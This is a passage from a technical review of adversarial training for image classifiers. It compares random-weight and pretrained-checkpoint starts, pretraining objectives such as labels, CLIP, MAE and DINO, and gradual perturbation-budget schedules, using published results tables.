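| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 62.1 / 33.5 | 69.5 / 41.8 | 69.5 / 42.1 | 70.2 / 45.9 |
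| ViT-S | 61.5 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 39.1 | 65.2 / 39.2 | 69.2 / 44.0 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 62.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 44.3 | 69.9 / 44.0 | 72.5 / 48.1 |

Starting from an ordinary checkpoint instead of random weights raised both robust and clean accuracy in all six networks. Robust accuracy rose by about 4.5 points for the two ConvNeXt-T networks and by 7 to 10 points for the other four, which are harder to train. Clean accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points.

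Heavy augmentation added about 5 points of robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing for the others, some of which lost clean accuracy. Longer training added 2 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4 to 6 for the rest. The plain ConvNeXt-T gained 11.5 points from the first column to the last, of which 4.5 came from the checkpoint, 4.9 from augmentation and 2.1 from longer training. The plain ViT-S gained 7.3, 0.1 and 4.8 points from the same three steps. These shares could be different if the steps were added in another order, but the table has no 300-epoch run from random weights to check this.

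Singh and colleagues also tested attacks that the training had not covered. Under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, starting from the checkpoint raised the plain ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 28.9% to 42.4% but lowered the plain ViT-S's from 35.5% to 34.5%. With a ConvStem, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points for the ConvNeXt-T and 7.9 points for the ViT-S. The checkpoint's benefit against other kinds of attack depends heavily on the network's first layers.

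### How strong was the random-weights baseline?

The runs from random weights used random crops as their only augmentation, and better recipes existed. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) added horizontal flips, colour changes, a larger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and an epsilon schedule, which raises the perturbation budget gradually at the start of training. Its ConvNeXt-T reached 44.4% robust accuracy from random weights, according to the comparison in Singh and colleagues. That is higher than both crops-only runs in the table, which reached 37.1% from random weights and 41.6% from a checkpoint. Its ViT-S reached 37.9%, which is above the 31.8% of the crops-only run from random weights but below the 39.1% of the run from a checkpoint.

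These runs use 110 epochs with a one-step attack, which takes about 50% more computation than 50 epochs with two steps. Even so, they show that much of the checkpoint's lead in the table is due to the baseline's weak training recipe.

Singh and colleagues also trained the ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem from its checkpoint for 50 epochs under three levels of augmentation, which allows a fairer comparison. Robust accuracy was 42.2% with crops only, 45.3% with the light augmentation of Debenedetti and colleagues, and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. When both models are trained with light augmentation, robust accuracy is about one point higher from the checkpoint than from random weights, and the ConvStem may account for some of that difference.

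The checkpoint has a clearer advantage in speed. With heavy augmentation and a one-step attack, the same network reached 46.4% after 50 epochs. The run by Debenedetti and colleagues, which also used a one-step attack, reached 44.4% after 110 epochs.

### Does a checkpoint stabilise the first epochs?

Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely. Singh and colleagues argue that the checkpoint is useful because its low loss on unaltered images helps get the network through the first stage of training.

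With random weights, the loss starts near 6.9 (ln 1,000), the value for assigning equal probability to each of 1,000 classes. The network then has to learn the differences between classes from images that an attack keeps altering to hide those differences. It can get stuck giving the same answer for every image, which no attack can change. A trained classifier already separates the classes, so adversarial training can focus on replacing the features that attacks exploit.

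Heavy augmentation makes the early stage of training even harder. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues gained 3.8 points of robust accuracy by leaving it out. They suggest that the attacks alone make optimisation difficult. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, the run failed. Their checkpoints for the small networks had already been through ordinary training with heavy augmentation, so the attacks were the only new difficulty.

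That failed run is the most direct evidence for the argument, but it doesn't prove that heavy augmentation requires a checkpoint. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had trained the larger ViT-B with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs, apparently from random weights. Singh and colleagues point out that such a long run allows the learning rate to rise more slowly at the start. A slower rise might also have prevented the ConvNeXt run from failing.

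A checkpoint doesn't guarantee a stable start. Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B from an ImageNet checkpoint with and without gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient used to update the weights. Without clipping, the gradient exploded at the beginning of training, and the network finished with 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as a network that gives every image the same answer, since the dataset has ten equally frequent classes. With clipping, it reached 85.5% clean and 48.3% robust accuracy.

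Weakening the attacks during the first epochs also helped networks that started from checkpoints. Mo and colleagues left randomly chosen patches unattacked and ignored part of the gradient when computing the attack, and they phased out both measures over 5 to 20 epochs. The gain in robust accuracy varied enormously:

- ConViT-B, a transformer designed to favour nearby patches early in training, rose from 34.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10.
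- ViT-B rose from 49.1% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10.
- On ImageNet-1k, with ten epochs of training at 4/255, ViT-B rose from 28.8% to 34.6%.
- Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image at several resolutions, rose from 37.9% to 38.6% in the same ImageNet test.

Weaker early attacks made a difference to at least some of these networks, which suggests that a low clean loss is not enough to stabilise the first stage of training. The stabilisation argument is probably right that the first epochs matter a great deal, especially for transformers. But a pretrained checkpoint is only one way to make those epochs easier. Others are gradient clipping, a slower rise in the learning rate and a gradual rise in the perturbation budget, and a checkpoint works better when combined with some of these.

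### Why did a larger pretraining set add nothing?

Singh and colleagues also tried checkpoints pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Starting from these instead of the ImageNet-1k checkpoints changed robust accuracy by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 for ConvNeXt-T after 300 epochs and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50 epochs. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

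One possible reason is the size of the target dataset. Fifty epochs on ImageNet-1k give the network 64 million attacked images to learn from, counting repeats. That much training may determine the features almost regardless of what the network learned before. A target dataset of only a few thousand images determines much less about the features, so the checkpoint has more influence on the result.

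Target size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mo and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images. Their ImageNet-21k checkpoint gave slightly lower robust accuracy than the ImageNet-1k one. It may matter more whether a network is failing to generalise or failing to fit its training set. Pretraining on more images should help a network that fits its training set under attack but fails on new images. A network that still struggles to fit its training set needs more training time or an easier start, which any well-trained checkpoint can provide. The networks in the ImageNet table seem closer to the second case, since all six kept improving when training went from 50 to 300 epochs.

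The test may also have hidden a difference, because the ImageNet-21k checkpoints had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k labels before adversarial training and may have lost some of what they learned from the larger dataset. The result therefore applies to ImageNet-21k checkpoints fine-tuned this way, with ImageNet-1k as the target. It doesn't show whether broader pretraining helps on a small dataset with unfamiliar classes.

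### A better start or just more training?

In the ImageNet comparison, the checkpoint brings extra training as well as a better start. Singh and colleagues count only the adversarial epochs when they compare computation. If a checkpoint took 300 epochs of ordinary training, the same computation would cover about 100 epochs of adversarial training with a two-step attack. A strict comparison would then set 50 adversarial epochs from the checkpoint against 150 from random weights, which the table does not include. The ConvStem networks also had up to 100 further epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training began.

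The last column of the table shows roughly how much longer training can help. Going from 50 to 300 epochs added about half as much robust accuracy as the checkpoint did for the plain ConvNeXt-T, and about two thirds as much for the plain ViT-S. Random weights might gain even more from a longer run, because they start further from a good solution. So training time could account for a good part of the checkpoint's benefit.

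Results for larger networks also suggest that random weights catch up in a long run. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained a ViT-B from random weights for 300 epochs and reached 53.5% robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with ConvStem from a checkpoint for 250 epochs and reached 54.7%. At 50 epochs, ConvStem alone added 2.6 points, more than the 1.2-point gap between these two networks. The training recipes differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence.

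*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of the starting weights from the effect of longer training. It trained convolutional networks from random weights on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and compared adversarial training at 8/255 throughout with a schedule whose first 20 epochs were ordinary training. The second schedule used no extra images and took about 17% less time, because ordinary epochs need no attack. It raised clean accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%. In two further CIFAR-10 comparisons, robust accuracy rose by 0.5 and 0.9 points, and on CIFAR-100 it fell by 0.4 points.

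The length of the ordinary phase also mattered. Robust accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the fully adversarial run when ordinary training took up 10% to 30% of the epochs, but fell by 1 point at 40% and by 5 points at 60%. An ordinary phase that is too long therefore takes up epochs the network needs to learn to resist attacks. A downloaded checkpoint avoids this problem because its ordinary training doesn't use up any of the adversarial epochs.

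The experiment's baselines reached only 36% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Mo and colleagues reached 49% with a ResNet-50 from an ImageNet checkpoint. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to test ImageNet, where failed starts are a greater danger. Twenty epochs of ordinary training also produce a much weaker classifier than a public checkpoint. Still, the experiment shows that starting from ordinarily trained weights can improve clean accuracy without extra training time. It gives little evidence that doing so raises final robust accuracy by itself.

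Someone who downloads a checkpoint doesn't have to do the ordinary training themselves, so they benefit from the gain after 50 epochs whatever its cause. The objection matters more to someone who plans to train for several hundred epochs on a dataset as large as ImageNet, because by then the lead over a well-tuned run from random weights may have shrunk to about a point.

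## Which objective comes out ahead when the architecture is the same?

A fair comparison of pretraining objectives requires putting several checkpoints of one architecture through the same adversarial fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, has the widest set of such comparisons. In its published scores, label prediction and CLIP are roughly level when the architecture is the same, and the choice of fine-tuning loss can reverse their order. The paper's summary nevertheless reports the best results for label prediction.

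### How the study worked

Heuillet and colleagues collected 40 public checkpoints in 19 architectures, with 5 to 90 million weights. Of these, 26 were trained to predict labels, 20 in one round and six in two, first on a larger version of ImageNet and then on ImageNet-1k. Three are CLIP checkpoints, two are fusion checkpoints, four learned from images without labels, and the other five are robust checkpoints.

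Each checkpoint was fine-tuned on six datasets, once with classic adversarial training and once with TRADES. The results below come from runs that updated every weight for 50 epochs. Robust checkpoints ranked highest in runs that used less compute, with only 5 epochs or a frozen backbone, but the best of them ranked ninth in the 50-epoch runs.

The datasets are small, covering flower species (1,020 training images), land use in aerial photographs (1,428), pet breeds (3,128), aircraft models (3,334), everyday objects (5,899) and car models (6,922). Each weight update used 1,042 images, so 50 epochs amount to about 50 updates on the flowers and 350 on the cars. Such short runs favour checkpoints that adapt quickly, and the ranking could change with longer training.

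Classic adversarial training and TRADES used the same training attack, ten steps of APGD with a budget of 4/255. Heuillet and colleagues fixed β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, at 1. Classic adversarial training has no such setting, so tuning β would have given TRADES an unfair advantage. A β this low probably favours clean accuracy over robust accuracy.

Each finished network then faced five test conditions:

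- unaltered images
- AutoAttack under the l-infinity norm with a budget of 4/255
- AutoAttack under the l2 norm with a budget of 2
- AutoAttack under the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to pixel values, with a budget of 75
- common corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at the middle of five strengths

Only the l-infinity test uses the norm and budget of the training attack. The l1 and l2 tests show whether the robustness carries over to attacks under other norms.

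The robust accuracies may be higher than a standard AutoAttack test would give. Heuillet and colleagues explain in an appendix that their test code moves on to the next perturbation with each new image. If the code also rotates through AutoAttack's four component attacks this way, it tests each image against only one of them. The same procedure applies to every checkpoint, so it should affect the ranking less than the scores.

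### How the two scores work

The sum score adds up the 30 accuracies of a checkpoint trained with a given loss, one for each combination of dataset and test condition. The highest sum score is 19.79, which is a mean accuracy of 66.0%.

The Borda score uses only the order of the results. Each of the 30 tests ranks all 80 combinations of checkpoint and loss, and a combination earns one point for every rank below its own:

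$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

Here v is a test, and m_v is the lowest rank in that test, which is 80 unless there are ties. Coming first in every test would earn 30 × 79 = 2,370 points. The leading combination has 2,281, an average of fourth place.

Mean accuracy and the Borda score can rank checkpoints differently. With TRADES, a ConvNeXt-B pretrained with CLIP on LAION-Aesthetics, a set of image-text pairs selected for visual appeal, has a mean accuracy of 60.8% and a Borda score of 1,992. A ConvNeXt-B with two rounds of label training has a lower mean accuracy, 56.7%, but a slightly higher Borda score, 2,001. The CLIP network must therefore be far ahead in some tests and behind in others. Mean accuracy is the better measure of how much a checkpoint helps, because the Borda score depends only on rank, so a lead of a tenth of a point over the next checkpoint counts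 as much as a lead of ten points.

### ConvNeXt-B: labels and CLIP are close

The ranking includes six ordinary ConvNeXt-B checkpoints. The table gives sum scores with mean accuracies in brackets.

| ConvNeXt-B pretraining | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-22k labels | 19.79 (66.0%) | 15.99 (53.3%) |
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 19.40 (64.7%) | 15.42 (51.4%) |
| CLIP on LAION-Aesthetics | 18.24 (60.8%) | 14.51 (48.4%) |
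| ImageNet-22k labels, then ImageNet-1k labels | 17.02 (56.7%) | 15.13 (50.4%) |
| ImageNet-1k labels | 16.42 (54.7%) | 14.39 (48.0%) |
| Fusion | 14.63 (48.8%) | 9.76 (32.5%) |

Pretraining on ImageNet-22k labels scores highest with both losses, but CLIP on LAION-2B is only 1.3 points behind with TRADES and 1.9 points behind with classic adversarial training. The choice of image-text pairs makes a larger difference, with CLIP on LAION-Aesthetics scoring 3.0 to 3.9 points lower than CLIP on LAION-2B.

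The Borda scores separate the top two more clearly than mean accuracy does. With TRADES, pretraining on ImageNet-22k labels ranks fourth on average and CLIP on LAION-2B ranks eleventh, so CLIP is less consistent, though its mean accuracy is almost as high.

The fusion checkpoint ranks last with both losses, 16 to 19 points below CLIP pretrained on LAION-2B. After CLIP pretraining, it was trained on labels twice, on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet and on ImageNet-1k. Its file name also indicates extra augmentation and regularisation, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap.

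A final round of training on ImageNet-1k labels also lowers the score of the ImageNet-22k checkpoint, by 9.2 points with TRADES and 2.9 with classic adversarial training. This round may also have removed the advantage of Singh and colleagues' ImageNet-21k checkpoints. But the effect is not consistent across architectures. The ranking has ten pairs of results that compare checkpoints with and without such a round after pretraining on a larger set of labels. The round lowered the score in seven pairs and raised it in three, with an average loss of 2.8 points.

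### ViT-B: the loss changes the order

The ViT-B checkpoints cover more objectives, including masked autoencoding and DINO. The fusion checkpoint and the plain CLIP checkpoint have the same short name in the published ranking, so readers can distinguish them only by the pretraining strategy column.

| ViT-B pretraining | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion (CLIP on LAION-2B, then ImageNet-1k labels) | 15.24 (50.8%) | 5.82 (19.4%) |
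| CLIP on LAION-2B | 12.83 (42.8%) | 8.55 (28.5%) |
| ImageNet-1k labels | 12.50 (41.7%) | 11.31 (37.7%) |
| MAE | 10.92 (36.4%) | 10.65 (35.5%) |
| ImageNet-22k labels | 9.20 (30.7%) | 8.74 (29.1%) |
| ImageNet-22k labels, then ImageNet-1k labels | 7.77 (25.9%) | 7.51 (25.0%) |
| DINO | 5.33 (17.8%) | 6.64 (22.1%) |

Fusion ranks first with TRADES but last with classic adversarial training, where it scores 31 points lower. CLIP drops 14 points and falls from second to fourth place. Pretraining on ImageNet-1k labels drops only 4 points and MAE less than 1, so they take the top two places.

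This may be partly because TRADES lets a network learn the new classes from unaltered images even while it still fails on every attacked one. Checkpoints whose features break down badly at the start of training would benefit more.

However, this doesn't explain why ConvNeXt-B gains about as much from TRADES after pretraining on ImageNet-22k labels (12.7 points) as after CLIP pretraining (13.3 points). The scoring may also favour TRADES, because clean images and common corruptions make up two fifths of the sum score, and a low β favours clean accuracy.

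### Checkpoints that learned without labels

The study's fairest comparison of objectives uses three ViT-B checkpoints, one pretrained with ImageNet-1k labels, one with MAE and one with DINO. All three learned from the same images, so neither architecture nor dataset size can explain the differences. The checkpoint pretrained with labels scores 5.2 points higher than MAE with TRADES and 2.2 points higher with classic adversarial training. MAE scores 18.6 points higher than DINO with TRADES and 13.4 points higher with classic adversarial training.

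MAE does surprisingly well after adversarial fine-tuning, given its weakness under attack after standard fine-tuning. DINO does surprisingly poorly, since it had beaten MAE both in linear probing and under PGD in *Battle of the Backbones*.

EVA-02 has the highest score of any checkpoint pretrained without labels. Its base model reached a sum score of 17.60 (58.7%) with TRADES, which ranks sixth of the 80 combinations by Borda score and is 22 percentage points above MAE's ViT-B with TRADES. It reached 13.16 (43.9%) with classic adversarial training.

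This lead can't be attributed to masked prediction alone, because EVA-02 also has its own transformer architecture with smaller patches, more pretraining images than MAE and a CLIP-type teacher. The study includes no EVA-02 network pretrained on labels, so the effect of the objective can't be separated from that of the architecture. A smaller EVA-02 model reached only 27.9% with TRADES. The ranking lists it under the base model's name, so only the size column distinguishes the two.

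Heuillet and colleagues also report that self-supervised checkpoints gain far more from size than others. They measure the gain as the difference between the average scores of large and medium networks, divided by the mean of the two averages. It is 80% for checkpoints pretrained on images alone and 43% for those with one round of labels. But their ranking counts the DINO ViT-B as medium, although it is the same size as the other ViT-B networks and their own list of checkpoints counts it as large. Moving it to the large group lowers the 80% to about 43%, so the apparent advantage disappears.

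### Why the paper names two winners

Heuillet and colleagues list as a key finding that, with enough computation, "supervised pre-training yields best robust generalization". In their more detailed discussion, they write that CLIP has the best average performance and fusion the second best. Both statements can be true, because a label-trained checkpoint has the best single result while CLIP has the best average.

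With TRADES, the average Borda score is 1,833 for the three CLIP checkpoints, 1,614 for the two fusion checkpoints, 1,582 for the six with two rounds of labels and 1,174 for the 20 with one round. Most of CLIP's lead over the last two groups comes from network size. All the CLIP and fusion checkpoints are large, with 80 to 90 million weights, but only four of the six with two rounds of labels and five of the 20 with one round are. Those four average 1,736, and those five average 1,702.

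Even among large networks, the categories contain different architectures. Two of the three CLIP checkpoints are ConvNeXt-B, an architecture that does well with most objectives in this study. A fairer average gives equal weight to ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B and to both losses:

| Pretraining | Mean accuracy over both architectures and both losses |
|---|---|
| CLIP on LAION-2B | 46.8% |
| ImageNet-1k labels | 45.5% |
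| ImageNet-22k labels | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-22k labels, then ImageNet-1k labels | 39.5% |
| Fusion | 37.9% |

The top three averages are within 2.1 points of each other, but results differ widely between architectures. ImageNet-22k labels lead on ConvNeXt-B and do poorly on ViT-B, while results with ImageNet-1k labels are more even. It is hard to conclude from these results that either labels or CLIP is generally the better starting point.

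### Is the difference due to the objective or the data?

CLIP can't be trained on ImageNet labels, and its checkpoints are pretrained on much larger datasets. According to its file name, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on 13 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, which is about ten thousand times the number of images in ImageNet-1k. If CLIP beats ImageNet-1k labels by 9.9 points on ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, the cause could be the captions, the number of images or their variety.

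The label-trained checkpoints show how much the data can matter when the objective stays the same. Four architectures have one checkpoint trained on ImageNet-1k labels and another trained on ImageNet-22k labels, without a second round. The table gives the change in mean accuracy from using the larger dataset.

| Architecture | TRADES | Classic adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | +11.2 points | +5.3 points |
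| ConvNeXt-T | −1.8 points | −3.6 points |
| ViT-B | −11.0 points | −8.5 points |
| ViT-S | −3.0 points | +12.4 points |

The eight changes average almost exactly zero, but their typical size is 7 points. More labelled images helped ConvNeXt-B with both losses and hurt ViT-B with both, so the architecture may affect how useful the larger dataset is. For ViT-S, whether the extra images helped or hurt depended on the loss.

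Research on ordinary fine-tuning also gives reason to doubt that more pretraining data is always better. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* found that networks pretrained on the richest and most diverse data were the least robust after fine-tuning on related tasks. That work did not study adversarial training, however, and the ConvNeXt-B results suggest the opposite.

Some public checkpoints were also pretrained with heavy augmentation and strong regularisation, and others with little of either. Heuillet and colleagues used existing checkpoints, so they could not vary the objective while keeping the rest of the pretraining recipe the same. A controlled test would pretrain one architecture on the same images for the same time, once with labels, once with captions and once with masked patches, then fine-tune each version against attacks.

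Only four of the 40 checkpoints were pretrained without using labels or captions directly. Two are EVA-02 models, which learned from a CLIP-type teacher, and the other two are an MAE ViT-B and a DINO ViT-B. The study includes no MoCo v3 or SimCLR checkpoints, so it provides no evidence about contrastive learning between views in the strict sense. DINO's low score might come from self-distillation, this particular checkpoint or poor fine-tuning settings.

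### How much could tuning and chance explain?

For each combination of checkpoint, loss and dataset, a program searched for good settings for up to 140 minutes. It could vary the learning rate and weight decay, separately for the backbone and the final layer, and whether the learning rate fell over time. Small networks get more trials than large ones within the time limit, which complicates comparisons across sizes. Checkpoints with the same architecture take about the same time per trial, so comparisons between them are fairer.

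But 140 minutes is a short search for a large network. Ngnawé and colleagues report that a similar 50-epoch run took 15 minutes to an hour on four newer processors. The search by Heuillet and colleagues ran on one older processor, so on the larger datasets it can hardly have completed more than two full runs of a ViT-B or ConvNeXt-B. Such search programs save time by abandoning settings that look weak early on, so they could miss good settings for a checkpoint that needs a slow start.

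Some very low scores look like failed runs. ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-1k labels has a mean accuracy of 9.1% with classic adversarial training and 30.5% with TRADES. A ConvNeXt-T pretrained on labels in two rounds falls from 55.0% with TRADES to 29.9% with classic adversarial training, although both one-round versions stay above 43%. The pretraining objective is the same in all these cases, so it cannot explain the drops. The fusion ViT-B's 31-point drop may also come from a failed run.

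Heuillet and colleagues trained each combination only once per dataset, presumably because the final results alone took about a year of processor time. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much the scores would change with a different random seed or hyperparameter search.

The choice of test images adds a smaller uncertainty. Each accuracy is measured on 1,000 images (420 for land use), so its standard error is about 1.6 points (2.4 for land use). Averaging over six datasets reduces this to about 0.7 points, even if the five test conditions use the same images and so add no independent information. The difference between two mean accuracies has a standard error of about one point, so the choice of test images alone could produce a gap of up to about two points.

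### Do clean and robust accuracy give the same order?

A checkpoint could in principle have a high sum score mainly because of its clean accuracy. Heuillet and colleagues measured how closely the rankings under different test conditions agree. In the 50-epoch runs, the average absolute Spearman correlation was about 0.80 across all 80 combinations and lowest on the pet dataset, at 0.68. Clean accuracy agreed best with accuracy on common corruptions and least with accuracy under l1 attacks. Checkpoints with very different sum scores therefore probably differ in robust accuracy too, but two with similar scores may well rank in the reverse order under attack.

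Ngnawé and colleagues report clean and robust accuracy separately for four of the same checkpoints, using classic adversarial training at 4/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, ViT-B reached 68.1% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet-1k labels, compared with 31.9% and 15.5% when pretrained with CLIP. ConvNeXt-B reached 83.3% and 61.5% after two rounds of training on labels, compared with 61.8% and 42.1% with CLIP. Pretraining on labels gave higher clean and robust accuracy than CLIP in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets. In the tenth comparison, all accuracies were below 7%.

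These results agree with the ranking for ViT-B under classic adversarial training, but not for ConvNeXt-B, where CLIP is one point ahead of two rounds of training on labels. The two studies used different sets of tasks, and Ngnawé and colleagues allowed only 30 minutes for tuning and chose the settings by clean accuracy. Their CLIP results also improved greatly when the perturbation budget rose gradually during training, so CLIP's rank evidently depends a lot on how the fine-tuning is done.

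### Which differences are large enough to trust?

Changing only the number of labelled pretraining images typically raised or lowered the mean accuracy by 7 points. A gap between objectives should count as good evidence only if it is clearly larger than that and favours the same objective with both losses.

On ViT-B, the DINO checkpoint scores 16 to 24 points below the one trained with ImageNet-1k labels and 13 to 19 below MAE, and all three learned from the same images. The deficit is probably real for this DINO checkpoint in short runs at a fixed perturbation budget, though better settings might reduce it. On ConvNeXt-B, the fusion checkpoint scores at least 16 points below both CLIP on LAION-2B and the checkpoint trained with ImageNet-22k labels. The result is the opposite for ViT-B with TRADES, so this is evidence against one fusion checkpoint and only weak evidence about fusion in general.

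On ViT-B, pretraining with ImageNet-1k labels beats MAE with both losses, but the lead is too small to be reliable. CLIP beats ImageNet-1k labels by 1.1 points with TRADES but trails by 9.2 with classic adversarial training, so neither is consistently better. On ConvNeXt-B, CLIP beats ImageNet-1k labels by 9.9 points with TRADES but only 3.4 with classic adversarial training, so its lead is at best suggestive. The order of CLIP and ImageNet-22k labels on ConvNeXt-B is uncertain because the gap is under two points.

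Architecture makes a larger and more consistent difference. Five kinds of pretraining are available for both ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B: the three kinds of label training, CLIP on LAION-2B, and fusion. With two losses for each, ConvNeXt-B scores higher in nine of the ten comparisons, by 10 to 35 points. It trails only with fusion pretraining and the TRADES loss, by 2 points.

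## Why can CLIP fail at a fixed attack strength and lead when the strength rises gradually?

CLIP's rank also depends on how the perturbation budget changes during training. Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a CLIP ConvNeXt-B on photographs of cars at a fixed budget of 4/255, and it learned almost nothing. They then repeated the run with the same checkpoint, learning rate and number of epochs, but started without attacks and raised the budget gradually. This time the network beat a label-trained ConvNeXt-B by 16 points of robust accuracy.

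### Six checkpoints and five tasks

Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used six ordinary checkpoints. A ViT-B and a ResNet-50 were trained on ImageNet-1k labels. A ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B were trained on ImageNet-22k labels and then on ImageNet-1k labels. A second ViT-B and a second ConvNeXt-B came from CLIP pretraining on LAION-2B.

The five tasks were to recognise 100 aircraft variants (Aircraft), 196 car models (Stanford Cars), 200 bird species (CUB), 120 dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and 257 kinds of object (Caltech256). Every run updated all weights for 50 epochs with classic adversarial training. The attack was APGD, with 7 steps in training and 10 in testing.

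For each checkpoint and task, the researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay at a fixed attack strength, then reused those settings when the strength rose gradually. If the tuning favoured either method, it favoured the fixed strength.

### Delayed adaptation

In standard fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. When the training images are attacked, accuracy can stay near zero for much of the run. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this delay on the Swin-B and the label-trained ViT-B, at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. They defined the start of adaptation as the point when clean accuracy on validation images first passed 5%. At 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The Swin-B finished with clean accuracies of 80.0% on Caltech256, 60.2% on Cars and 7.7% on Aircraft.

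Longer delays correlated with worse final results, at above 0.9. Part of this follows from how the delay is defined, since a network that has not passed 5% by epoch 45 has little time left to reach high accuracy, and some runs never passed it. A larger budget also makes the task harder, so it could separately lengthen the delay and lower the final accuracy. The researchers think the delay probably causes the poor results, but they list this as an open question.

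A network that starts to adapt late has fewer epochs left, and it also has to learn the task in smaller steps, which may set it back further. The learning rate in these runs falls along a cosine curve, to about half its peak by epoch 25 and about a third by epoch 30.

Nobody measured the delay for the CLIP checkpoints, but their final accuracies suggest that it was very long on the harder tasks. At a fixed budget of 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B finished with 2.8% clean accuracy on Cars and 3.1% on Aircraft, and the CLIP ViT-B finished with 4.9% and 5.0%. All four are at or below the level that marks the start of adaptation. An original CLIP network in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) classified 52.1% of unaltered Cars images correctly before any fine-tuning. It may not be the same CLIP network, but the gap is so large that the fixed-budget run must have made much of CLIP's pretrained information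 about cars unusable.

### The epsilon schedule

To avoid the delay, Ngnawé and colleagues let the network learn the task before the attacks become strong. At epoch t, the training attack may use a share α(t) of the target budget:

$$\epsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{target}},\qquad \alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

The first 12 epochs are standard fine-tuning. The attack budget then rises linearly to its full size at epoch 37 and stays there for the remaining 13 epochs. At epoch 20, the budget is (20 − 12)/25 = 0.32 of its target, or 1.28/255 for a target of 4/255 and 2.56/255 for a target of 8/255.

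The two turning points come from Swin-B on Aircraft, the worst case in the delay measurements. With standard fine-tuning, it reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11, so 12 epochs seemed enough to learn a task. Its average delay at a fixed budget was about 37 epochs, so the schedule keeps the attacks below full strength for that long. The same turning points apply to every checkpoint and task, so CLIP's good results can't come from a schedule chosen to suit CLIP.

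Before this study, Debenedetti and colleagues found that raising the attack strength gradually over the first 20 epochs improved both clean and robust accuracy in a vision transformer trained from random weights. They also cited evidence that ResNets gain little from such a warm-up. In this study, the ResNet-50 started from a pretrained checkpoint and did gain on some tasks. On Cars, its clean accuracy rose from 4.2% to 70.0% and its robust accuracy from 2.9% to 19.3%. But its robust accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on Caltech256 and Dogs.

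### The reversal

With the attack strength fixed at 4/255 on Stanford Cars, the label-trained ConvNeXt-B reached 69.6% clean and 43.2% robust accuracy, while the CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached 2.8% and 1.6%. When the strength rose gradually, the label-trained network reached 88.9% and 57.7%, and the CLIP network reached 90.9% and 74.1%.

CLIP does not lead on every task, however. The table gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 with the schedule.

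| Clean / robust accuracy | Aircraft | Caltech256 | Cars | CUB | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, labels | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 85.2 / 45.0 | 78.4 / 26.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 | 79.1 / 42.1 | 70.9 / 25.9 |
| ViT-B, labels | 58.6 / 13.2 | 78.7 / 41.7 | 73.4 / 19.1 | 73.4 / 23.6 | 70.7 / 15.7 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 69.8 / 33.9 | 74.8 / 46.6 | 86.7 / 58.6 | 74.4 / 35.7 | 63.2 / 20.9 |

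The CLIP ViT-B has higher robust accuracy than the label-trained ViT-B on all five tasks, by 5 points on Caltech256 and Dogs and by almost 40 on Cars. Its clean accuracy is lower on Caltech256 and Dogs. Among the ConvNeXt-B networks, CLIP has higher robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars, but lower on Caltech256 and CUB. The half-point difference on Dogs is too small to be meaningful.

The ViT-B comparison favors CLIP more than the ConvNeXt-B comparison does, because the label-trained ViT-B learned only from ImageNet-1k, while the label-trained ConvNeXt-B also learned from the much larger ImageNet-22k.

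At 8/255, fixed-budget training fails even more often, and the schedule makes a larger difference. The next table shows each of the six checkpoints' averages over the five tasks.

| Clean / robust accuracy | Fixed, 4/255 | Schedule, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Schedule, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, labels | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |
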